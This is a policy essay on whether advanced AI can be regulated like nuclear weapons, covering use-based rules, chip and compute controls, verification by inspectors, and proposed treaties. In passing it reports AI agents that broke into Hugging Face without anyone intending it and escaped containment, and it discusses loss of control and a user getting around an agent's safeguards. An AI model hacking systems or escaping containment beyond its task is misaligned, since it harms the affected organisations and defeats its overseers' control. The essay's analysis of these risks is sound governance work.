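A steady improvement in ability can also cause a steep rise in danger. If a cyberattack has ten steps that must all succeed, a model that completes each step 80% of the time will complete the whole attack about 11% of the time (0.8<sup>10</sup>). At 95% per step, it will succeed about 60% of the time, and at 99%, about 90%. These figures are only illustrative, because real attackers can retry a failed step and steps are rarely independent, but they show how a modest improvement could turn a model that needs an expert's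 help into one that doesn't.

AI Frontiers accepts that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting lead, which would make it more like nuclear weapons, but calls the idea ambiguous and unproven. This exception is large because many supporters of a treaty worry most about superintelligence. The argument that AI's value arrives gradually is a good reason not to treat today's chatbots like nuclear weapons, but it does almost nothing to weaken the case for limiting superintelligence.

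### Regulating what people do with AI

The best argument for regulating how AI is used comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe an attacker who uses AI to trick a company's employee into giving away a password. The attacker asks one model to collect public information about the employee and another to write a persuasive email. Neither request is harmful in itself, and nothing in the second one shows whether the email is for marketing or for fraud. Developers who make the model refuse such requests will hinder some criminals but also block many honest customers. Narayanan and Kapoor think this problem is inherent, so the main defences have to be outside the model, in email filters, secure browsers and staff training.

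Klyman and Piliero apply similar reasoning to states. China and the United States can't stop each other from learning to hack, but in 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi pledged not to use hacking to steal intellectual property. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit dangerous manoeuvres at sea without limiting the ships. Klyman and Piliero argue that rules about behaviour last longer because they don't depend on the details of the technology. They also want companies to assess the risks of advanced models in secure facilities before release, and they suggest that states notify each other of large training runs.

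A rule against harmful uses assumes that someone is using the system to do harm. Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to break into Hugging Face. Laws against hacking usually require intent, so it isn't clear who would have broken them. A court might hold the developer responsible for carelessness, but only after the attack.

The economist Noah Smith thinks this change from answering questions to acting makes AI a weapon. In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one* (2026), he imagines an angry teenager who gets around an agent's safeguards and tells it to design a deadly virus and order a sample from a laboratory. No current agent is known to be able to do this, and the laboratory might refuse the order. But if it worked, a law against biological weapons would do little good, because the teenager would already have broken it and the threat of prison doesn't deter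 someone who expects civilisation to end. Patel's own examples of uses to ban, such as cyberattacks, are already crimes.

Smith also considers why people may own cars, which can kill a crowd, but not tanks with working guns. His answer is that banning cars would devastate the economy, and he accepts that keeping ordinary people from using AI agents would also do economic harm. But a driver can kill dozens of people at most. If any car could kill a million, governments would restrict cars however useful they were. Restricting a general-purpose technology does more damage to the economy, but being general-purpose doesn't limit how much harm the technology can do.

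### Whether defence works better than withholding

Critics of non-proliferation usually propose an alternative policy for governments. Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, which is society's ability to absorb attacks and recover from them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends reducing the harm from a given AI ability once a given number of people have it. The paper recommends this in addition to limits on developers, which it predicts will become less practical as their number grows.

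The best evidence for this objection comes from computer security. Fuzzers are programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs to see what makes it fail. For years they have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) points out that fuzzers became mainly a tool for defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do. Withholding good AI models could therefore leave defenders worse off, while determined attackers trained their own. *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) proposes AI that learns a system's normal behavior and, like an immune system, reacts when something looks wrong.

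How well this works depends on the field. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine against a new virus takes months to develop and produce. Amodei thinks attackers have a strong advantage in biology. Kapoor and Narayanan would try to stop biological attacks earlier, by screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI. Even in software, a fix may not be installed in time. WannaCry disrupted British hospitals two months after the fix for it became available. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks, and admit that the US government has done little to prepare them.

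Withholding a model can give defenders time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, proposes making better use of what she calls adaptation buffers. The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* describes a buffer as the time between the first demonstration of a new ability, usually at great expense, and when it becomes widely available. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the best models are at most a few months ahead of those anyone can get. They accept that short restrictions might help, but a hospital that needs two years to replace its old computers will gain little from a four-month delay. This is a good argument for spending money on defence now, but a weaker one against the delay, which might still protect everyone who can act within four months.

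Resilience is least convincing as a response to the risk of losing control of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call such a catastrophe a speculative risk, one whose true probability might be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but better measurements later ruled out a collision. Narayanan and Kapoor want research to reduce the uncertainty about AI in the same way, and they object to restricting people's freedom on the basis of fears that reasonable people can reject. But astronomers could measure the asteroid's path without affecting it. Researchers can learn a good deal from weaker AI systems, but the most direct way to test whether people can control a superintelligence would be to build one.

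Other critics question the word "normal". *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, this doesn't show that AI will resemble earlier technologies. Its policy conclusions are still close to Kapoor and Narayanan's, because it opposes slowing the West's defences while adversaries speed up their attacks. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. As Kapoor and Narayanan themselves recognise, the speed of adoption matters less for misuse than for jobs, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for a company to reorganise its work.

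Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some measures they favour, including the release of open-weight models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course. But nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded, so a change of course would affect only later models.

### Who would hold the power

Any rule strong enough to stop a dangerous model also gives someone the power to stop a harmless one, and this worries Patel more than the economic cost. He thinks terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" are so vague that a future despot could use them against any model he disliked. The despot might call a model manipulative for criticising the government's tariffs, or a threat to national security for refusing to help with surveillance.

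Patel estimates that using AI to monitor the roughly 100 million security cameras in the United States would cost about $30 billion a year. This assumes that a model processes one frame from each camera every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens (the small units in which models process data) per frame and 10 cents per million tokens. He also assumes that the price of a given level of ability falls tenfold each year, which would bring the cost to about $3 million by 2030. The price may fall more slowly, but a large state could easily afford even a tenth of today's cost.

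Kapoor and Narayanan fear that the controls would keep growing. Because open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones, a government serious about non-proliferation would have to restrict those too, and then perhaps online access to capable models. They ask supporters of strict rules where they would stop. In the 1990s the US government limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later relaxed the rules, and encryption now protects online banking. Limits could also concentrate the market. If most products relied on a few approved models, one flaw could affect them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

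These are serious dangers, but leaving AI unregulated wouldn't remove them. Patel himself thinks that wider access to AI would make surveillance easier, because if the leading companies refused to help a government, it could use an open-weight model a year behind the best. He therefore wants laws that limit what governments may do with AI. A country could pass such laws and also require tests of frontier models.

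The dispute with Anthropic also shows that a government doesn't need an AI law to put pressure on an AI company. According to Patel, officials threatened Anthropic with a 2018 law meant to keep Chinese components out of military equipment and a 1950s law meant to keep steel mills running during the Korean War. A narrow law with a right of appeal might restrain officials more than old laws they can stretch. Amodei would limit the power to block a model to his four dangers and add safeguards against political favouritism. These limits don't fully answer Patel's objection, because one of the four dangers is loss of control, and an official could claim that any model that disobeys the government is out of control.

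Wiblin, who has called for more government oversight of AI for years, rejects the charge that Anthropic's supporters are hypocrites for wanting regulation but opposing the Pentagon. Someone can want safety inspectors for aircraft without wanting the government to decide where each plane flies.

Power could become concentrated even without regulation. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores the possibility that human-level AI would itself concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions. Smith argues that no state can let a private company control something stronger than the state's army. Amodei, who runs an AI company, recalls the East India Company and says that neither governments nor companies can safely be trusted with full control of AI.

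Patel agrees that it would be unacceptable for only one private company to be able to build such systems. He opposes government control mainly because he expects many companies to be able to build them. If he is right, the risk of tyranny would be lower because no single company could dominate the others, but the weakest-link problem would get worse because an accident would be more likely with many developers.

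### Three cases

A country could have two rules for AI. One would punish people who use AI to cause harm and apply existing standards in fields such as medicine. The other would follow Amodei's proposal, requiring tests for models above a compute threshold and creating a power to block their release.

A medical chatbot that advises patients on doses falls under the rule on uses. In the United States, the FDA regulates software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment. The company behind the chatbot probably built it on another developer's model, so the threshold would not apply to the company. That rule doesn't cover patients who ask the same question of an ordinary chatbot that nobody sells as a medical product. People still dispute whether the model's developer should share responsibility for a bad answer. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it could, because it can't foresee everything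 customers will do with a general model. None of this calls for controls like those on weapons, so the objection is right about this case.

An open-weight coding model is harder to regulate. A rule on uses covers a criminal who uses the model to break into a bank, if the police can find them. But someone who runs the model on their own computer leaves no record with the developer. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* concludes that an approach based on nuclear verification is insufficient when capable models can run on local hardware. A compute threshold applies only if the developer used enough compute to train the model. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that needs ten times the threshold today will need less than the threshold in a little over two years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, which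 would catch more and more harmless models, or test for ability directly.

A test would also have to measure what the coding model can do without its safeguards, because users can cheaply remove them with a little more training, as Klyman and Piliero note. People would still disagree about the result. The model can find flaws for both the bank and the burglar, and a regulator would have to judge how much it adds to the fuzzers and other models they already have. If a foreign developer released a similar model anyway, blocking this one would hurt domestic programmers without protecting anyone for long.

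The last case is a frontier model that testers have found able to attack networks unaided. The rule on uses applies only once an attack takes place, while the threshold rule applies before release. The threshold rule's burden is modest because it affects one model and leaves earlier ones on the market. Even Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a short restriction could help here, if defenders use the time to repair their systems. They would still disagree with Amodei about how long the government may block the model and how strong the evidence must be.

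But a power to block release doesn't cover what a developer does with the model in its own data centre. Like Fusco's duties, it would have come too late for the Hugging Face attack. To cover that case, the rule would have to apply during training and testing, and inspectors would need access to the developer's computers then. Such a rule would be much closer to nuclear safeguards than to drug approval.

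## Whether AI chips can be controlled as uranium is

Inspectors inside a developer's data centre would need something to measure. Nuclear inspectors measure uranium and plutonium, because those are the hardest parts of a bomb to get. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from published information. Within about three years they had a design that experts thought would work. But a design is useless without fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Uranium ore is fairly common, but turning it into fissile material is difficult, and nuclear safeguards depend on that difficulty.

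Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that AI chips could play the role uranium plays in nuclear control. Building a leading model takes chips, data, algorithms and skilled people. Data and algorithms are easy to copy. Talent is hard to measure, and a free country can't track its researchers the way it tracks plutonium. But chips can be counted, and whoever holds them can keep others from using them. A leading model also requires a great many chips. According to the paper, 20,000 of Nvidia's H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023, draw more than 25 megawatts even before cooling.

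### From the factory to the data centre

Very few companies can make a leading AI chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to produce almost all of the most advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that three companies make the fast memory an AI chip needs, and that TSMC dominates the packaging that joins memory and chip. By contrast, each type of dual-use equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to a count cited by Sastry and colleagues.

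The factory is therefore the best place to start counting chips. An inspectorate could record each serial number when the chip left the packaging plant and require a report whenever the chip changed hands. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on AI risk, think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. They add that governments could halt production as a last resort, because they would have to close so few plants.

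A register of chips would be incomplete without China's consent, because China has its own chip factories. American export controls also give China a reason to make better chips itself, and the more it succeeds, the sooner the register will lose its advantage.

Once chips leave the factory, they become much harder to follow. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), customers buy Nvidia's chips from Nvidia itself, from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, or through a few large distributors, which usually sell to a much larger number of small resellers around the world. A government can require a licence when a chip crosses a border, as the United States does for many destinations. But under American law, Nvidia isn't responsible for what a reseller does with a chip unless Nvidia knew that the reseller meant to divert it.

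An inspector at a data centre can check that the chips have arrived and try to find out what they are being used for. Many AI developers rent their computing power, so the cloud company may be the only one that knows who is using it. A customer abroad can rent chips that never leave the United States. Avellar and Grunewald treat control of such remote access as a possible later addition to American export rules.

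### How far the comparison holds

| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Gives off radiation, and enrichment leaves traces | No radiation, though a large data centre needs conspicuous power and cooling |
| Scarcity | Hard to produce, with many suppliers of equipment | Factories have made millions, but very few companies can |
| Civilian demand | Large for reactor fuel, small for weapons-grade material | Very large, including for the best chips |
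| Ageing | Remains usable for decades or longer | New chips offer twice the performance per dollar every two to two and a half years |
| Copying the product | Every bomb needs its own material | One trained model can yield any number of copies |

Sastry and colleagues point out several of these differences themselves. A detector at a port can pick up nuclear material but not a box of chips. Inspectors can also learn what a nuclear site was used for in the past. In Iran, the IAEA took samples at three undeclared sites and found man-made uranium particles that the government struggled to explain. An empty data centre contains no similar physical trace of what was trained there.

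Civilian demand for AI chips makes it harder to justify suspicion of those who hold them. A company could have many innocent reasons for owning 50,000 AI chips, while a country that secretly holds uranium enriched to 90% has very few. Most AI computing goes into running finished models rather than training new ones, according to estimates collected by Sastry and colleagues. The same chips can do both.

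Chips become outdated, which helps regulators in some cases. A hidden stock falls behind what rivals can buy, so a state can't stay at the frontier for long by hoarding. But old chips don't become slower, and better algorithms let them do more, so they may be good enough for someone who only wants to match a model from three years ago.

The comparison between chips and uranium is also slightly misleading. As Sastry and colleagues explain, a chip does the processing and is not the material being processed. It is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant. An inspector at an enrichment plant can count the centrifuges to find out how much it could produce, and test the uranium to find out what it has produced. An inspector at a data centre can count the chips, but nobody has a test nearly as good for what the chips have produced.

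Research into how models work internally might one day supply such a test. Its methods don't yet give results that all experts would accept, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

### Lessons from nuclear inspections

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) looked at how states checked compliance with three kinds of nuclear agreement: bans on acquiring weapons, limits on American and Russian arsenals, and bans on tests. He found no known major failure in the strongest widely used verification system for each kind, although weaker earlier systems had failed. This is limited evidence that the strongest systems work, because few states are known to have tried to cheat them.

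Baker found no case in which a state had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under full IAEA safeguards. States that cheated usually built secret plants instead. If AI followed the same pattern, inspections would work well at known data centres, and the danger would come from secret ones.

Baker concludes that checks on large-scale AI training could become about as manageable as nuclear ones, but only after much preparation. Engineers would have to find affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing the owner's secrets. This has some precedent in New START, under which American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles through soft covers that hid their design. Baker also wants states to start with a limited system that they can expand, as the IAEA did with research reactors. His rough calculations suggest that inspecting large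 data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less. He did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI.

### What exists and what is only a design

Two years later, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, worked out in more detail how the checks might operate. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared computing was what its owner said it was, and that no large amount went undeclared. The paper proposes six mostly independent ways to do this:

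- security features inside the chips, which could record what each chip does
- devices on the cables between chips, which could compare the traffic with the owner's account
- sensors for things like power use, which could show how much computing took place
- protection and rewards for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- spying by national intelligence agencies

The sensors would help inspectors account for a developer's computing. The developer would declare its training runs, and inspectors would repeat small parts of them on separate computers that both sides trusted. If the results matched, the inspectors would add up the computing in all the declared runs and compare it with the total implied by the sensors' power readings. Any large gap might mean that the developer had hidden a run.

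Even a small error in estimating how much computation a large group of chips has done could hide enough to train a powerful model. An H100 can do up to about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If 100,000 of them average 40% of that, they will do about 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days. A 5% error in estimating that total would leave about 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations unexplained, which is more than the EU's threshold for a model that may pose a systemic risk. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with very large plutonium plants.

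Most of this technology isn't ready. Some chips already have security features that might help, but Baker and colleagues expect that, until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could get around both these features and the external devices. Engineers still have to develop or identify suitable cable devices and sensors, build the trusted computers, and let experts try to defeat the system. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose its staff for loyalty. The proposals also cover only projects that use thousands of chips for months.

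Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful about the near term, because physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors who can walk through a data centre whenever they like don't need to trust its chips as much. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify.

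The draft would also allow limits on how fast chips can exchange data. Training a large model usually spreads a single calculation over thousands of chips that have to communicate constantly, whereas answering customers' questions needs much less communication. Slower connections could therefore let a company keep selling an existing model while making it hard to train a large new one. The distinction between training a model and running it has become less clear, though, because developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks and learn from the results, and attempting tasks involves a lot of the same work as answering customers' questions.

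The methods closest to use come from export controls. Avellar and Grunewald assess ten that the United States could introduce within about a year. Inspectors already visit sites, and exporters already check who their customers are. A newer idea is to locate a chip by how quickly it replies to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply four milliseconds after sending a request, the chip can't be more than 600 km away. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method highly effective, although no government yet uses it to enforce export controls. It would show that a chip was in Malaysia and not in China, but not what the chip was computing.

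Export officials also can't check very much. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency responsible for export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology. Avellar and Grunewald propose that private auditors do much of the checking, under an accreditation system that doesn't exist yet.

### Chips that nobody is watching

In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to the indictment, inspectors who came to look for the equipment saw replicas that didn't work. No court had yet tested the charges when Avellar and Grunewald described them. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection among the best methods, but if the charges are true, it can fail when inspectors count boxes without checking that the machines run.

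Nobody has a complete count of the chips already in use. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It attributed about 1.1 million more to China, and the other 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or owners it couldn't identify. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, but that roughly a million might remain unaccounted for.

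A million chips is about 5% of the total. At the speed assumed above, about 32,000 H100s could carry out a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days, so a million similar chips could do about thirty such runs at once. The million are almost certainly scattered among many owners, and governments may know more about them than Epoch can learn from public sources. Even so, a register that began today would start with a gap large enough to matter.

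How hard it is to find a hidden data centre depends mostly on its size. A very large one needs so much cooling equipment that it usually stands out in satellite images, whereas a small one looks like any other commercial building. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other parts of an agreement, such as tracking new chips from the factory and monitoring known data centres. They leave out legal and commercial obstacles and don't explain how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Those problems might defeat an agreement well before the technical ones do.

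### What better algorithms do to a fixed limit

The physics of a chain reaction doesn't change, so the 25 kg of uranium-235 that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity doesn't need to shrink every year. AI developers, however, keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing.

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today, and a treaty sets its limit there. If efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, then three years from now the same capability will take 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ *r*<sup>3</sup> operations. The last column of the table shows how many H100s could perform that many operations in 90 days at 40% of their top speed.

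| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed in three years | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10<sup>26</sup> | About 32,000 |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | About 1,200 |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | About 150 |

With a threefold yearly gain, a capability that needed one of the world's larger data centres could be produced in a modest one three years later, using far less computation than the legal limit. With a sixfold yearly gain, a well-funded university department could afford it. The limit would also stop holding back the largest developers. After three years of threefold gains, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would achieve as much as one of 2.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> does today.

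The true rate is uncertain. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language performance halved about every eight months, a gain of slightly less than threefold a year. In December 2025, Ho and other colleagues found somewhat higher rates using a different method. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Also in December 2025, he argued from a rough analysis that the gain might be as high as sixtyfold a year for developers catching up with a level that others had already reached.

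If sixtyfold gains each year lasted three years, a single H100 could do in about two weeks what now takes 32,000 of them three months. That seems very unlikely. Scher's figure is better evidence that followers can catch up quickly for a while than that such gains can continue for years.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting an expert panel lower the limit whenever a new model matches an older one's test results with less computing. This would keep the limit up to date, but it would also catch more harmless projects. If the computing needed fell sixfold each year, rules written for a few companies with 32,000 chips would apply three years later to anyone with 150, and inspectors would have far more places to visit.

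### Copied weights and Stewart's objection

Controlling chips is much less effective once a model exists, which Sastry and colleagues regard as an important limit of their comparison. A country that steals a bomb design still has to enrich the uranium, but one that steals a model's weights gets the result of all the computing that went into training it. The researchers estimate that running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips, even if training the model took tens of thousands.

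Publishing a model's weights gives everyone what a thief would get by stealing them. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. If a dangerous capability appeared in a leading company's model in January, anyone might be able to download a model with a similar one by May. The gap is an average over many tests, so it could be longer or shorter for any particular skill.

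A limit on computing could still slow the spread of open-weight models, because the companies that publish them need large numbers of chips too. If inspectors could watch all of the big data centres, they could detect the training of an open-weight model as easily as that of a secret one, and help stop the next dangerous model from reaching the public. But a treaty that limited only American companies would not slow the spread for long.

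Ian Stewart, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, is the critic most closely associated with the view that software can't be safeguarded like nuclear material. *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (Stewart, 2023) responds to OpenAI's proposal for an international agency. Hatz credits Stewart with the point that AI is digital and difficult to detect. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* similarly summarises the objection, saying that safeguards are hard to apply to AI because it is intangible.

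Stewart is right about software, and people who want to control chips largely agree with him. They turned to hardware because nobody can weigh or seal an algorithm. Controlling chips answers his objection as long as training a dangerous model takes a large data centre, but not for a model that has already been trained, because that model is a file.

He also argues that states will act together only after they agree that a threat is real and what it is, and in 2023 he thought nobody had yet shown a credible way for AI to destroy the world. The history of nuclear controls fits his view of the timing, since governments strengthened them mostly after crises such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. But the IAEA could respond to that discovery partly because it already had inspectors and legal powers, which is a good reason to build a modest system for AI before everyone agrees on the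 danger.

### How much time chip control could buy

New and dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in the largest data centres, which inspectors can monitor most easily. Sastry and colleagues therefore think controlling compute may affect when a capability spreads, and to whom, more than whether it spreads. How long controls delay the spread depends on how small a project inspectors can detect.

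If they can reliably find any project down to a hundredth of the size that the capability first needs, the protection lasts until efficiency has improved a hundredfold. That takes log 100 ÷ log *r* years, where *r* is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. The protection lasts about 4.2 years if efficiency improves threefold a year, 2.6 years if it improves sixfold, and a little over a year at Scher's highest rate. Faster chips would shorten all these periods, and a leak of the weights would end the protection immediately.

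During that time a well-run system could count new chips, confirm that most of them were where they should be, and detect a very large training run at a data centre it had access to. Inspectors would be much less able to judge whether the resulting model was safe. They would probably miss a small project, and they could not tell how many copies of a model existed.

A few years would give defenders much more time to adapt than the few months they have now. But it is well short of 10 years, Wasil's lowest figure for how long it might take to learn to build advanced AI safely. To gain a full decade, governments would have to keep lowering the limit or slow research on better algorithms. Inspectors can't count algorithms, because they are ideas that fit in a published paper.

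## Treaties and agencies proposed on the model of weapons control

Some people who want an AI treaty would restrict chips and ban certain kinds of research on algorithms. Others would put no limit on training and ask only for shared safety standards and a record of accidents. Proposals between these extremes copy parts of the nuclear system, such as its inspectors or its offer of benefits to countries that accept limits.

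### Common standards and a register of incidents

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, published an open letter about AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. According to Tamindir's Turkish summary, *Yapay Zekânın Öncülerinden Uyarı* (2026), they asked companies that develop such models to keep them in highly secure isolation. They asked governments to set up an international body, with experts in AI and computer security, to write standards for safely running models connected to the internet. They also asked developers to report containment failures to this body and, in time, to the public. For now, the signatories want the models cut off from outside networks and placed under independent oversight, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

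This plan resembles laboratory biosafety more than arms control, because it would keep a hazard inside a sealed space without limiting how powerful the hazard may be. Press accounts of the letter mention no penalty for a developer that ignores the standards. The signatories think voluntary promises are inadequate, so national governments would presumably have to turn the standards into law. The register could be useful even without penalties, because several developers made similar mistakes in 2026 and might have learned from one another.

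LeCun did not sign the letter, though its diagnosis is close to his. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports that the signatories called some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that stronger sandboxes could have prevented. People can therefore support the proposed body without believing that AI might cause human extinction. But sandboxes don't stop customers from misusing a model after its release, and the letter doesn't cover models that are dangerous for reasons other than hacking.

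### An inspectorate for the largest projects

In May 2023 three of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. They proposed that an international authority oversee any project above a certain level of capability or compute. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA* quotes their proposal that the authority be able to inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, limit how widely they deployed a system, and set security requirements for it.

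The IAEA has few of these powers. Its safety standards are mostly advisory, and national regulators license the reactors. An agency that could restrict a company's product would be closer to an international licensing office. OpenAI's leaders did not set the threshold or say what would happen to a company that refused to obey. Commentators noted at the time that an agency modelled on the IAEA might have no authority to shut down such a company.

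OpenAI has since agreed to milder measures. On 9 November 2026 it joined nine other companies and six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers promised to publish the known risks of their models, help qualified outsiders evaluate them, and build in ways to shut them down. It says governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm, and that the signatories will study whether to create a mechanism for international cooperation. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions, as Libnanews'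 *International security of the AI* (2026) notes.

None of this withdraws the 2023 proposal. Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", Biometric Update reports. But the reported terms of the Paris Call give no international inspector any power over OpenAI. Tamindir also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI and Anthropic, weeks after joining a voluntary programme that let outside evaluators into their laboratories, were trying to limit what the evaluators could do with the information they gathered. Some limits are sensible, since publishing an unrepaired security flaw would help attackers. But IAEA inspectors respond to violations mainly by reporting them, and an evaluator who couldn't report a violation would be of little use to other countries.

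### Benefits in exchange for restraint

States may want something in return for accepting inspectors. President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech of 1953 offered other countries civil nuclear technology, and the NPT later included a similar exchange. In 2024 the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe proposed an AI version called Chips for Peace. The United States and its allies would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems widely, and work together to prevent countries outside the group from undercutting these commitments. They would start from a strong position because they control most of the supply of advanced chips.

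AI suits such a bargain better than nuclear technology does in one respect. Canada couldn't take back the plutonium that India had made in a Canadian-supplied reactor, but a company that provides AI over the internet can cut off a customer at any time. This also makes the offer less attractive, because a government that had given up its own AI projects in exchange for access to American models would have had nothing to fall back on during the 18 days in June 2026 when Anthropic switched two of its models off.

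The bargain in Chips for Peace appeals most to countries that couldn't build a leading model anyway, since they give up the least. China could build one, but the plan starts without China as a member.

Also in 2024, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager proposed NPT+, which combines a non-proliferation agreement with norms about how the states that already have a dangerous technology may use it. They argue that, for powerful technologies with military uses, this is the only multilateral arrangement with a strong historical precedent. The norms would restrain the leading countries, which the NPT hardly does. For example, the United States and China might promise never to let AI attack each other's power grids. Like other rules about use, such a promise would offer little protection against loss of control.

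### A halt to superintelligence

The strictest proposals would stop developers from building superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". More than 1,500 people had signed when BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* covered it, and tens of thousands eventually did. The statement doesn't explain how to enforce the ban.

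Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have tried to work that out. The most complete legal text is If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its main limits are:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or do more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training on a finished model.
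- Anyone planning a run of between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP must have it reported to an international agency in advance, with all the training code, and wait for approval.
- Runs below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP need no approval.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared site that the agency monitors.

The main limit is a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and some existing models exceed it. MIRI's paper on the plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. The plan would let people keep using such models but ban training new ones with that much compute.

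The limits on chips don't fully enforce the limits on training. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so chips outside the monitored sites are little threat to the main ban. But they would take only about six months to reach 10<sup>23</sup>, so someone could use unmonitored chips to retrain a downloaded open-weight model beyond the legal limit. The drafters describe their numbers as guesses. The agency's head could tighten the limits immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the agency's council approved it.

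MIRI's draft would also restrict research on algorithms that make leading models more capable or cheaper to train. The agency would decide which projects to monitor and which to ban, and it could interview researchers and track where they work. A note to the draft cites David Luan, the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the money to develop a frontier model. Monitoring 150 people is feasible, but many more can find a useful improvement, and a ban on publishing such work would restrict some ordinary computer science.

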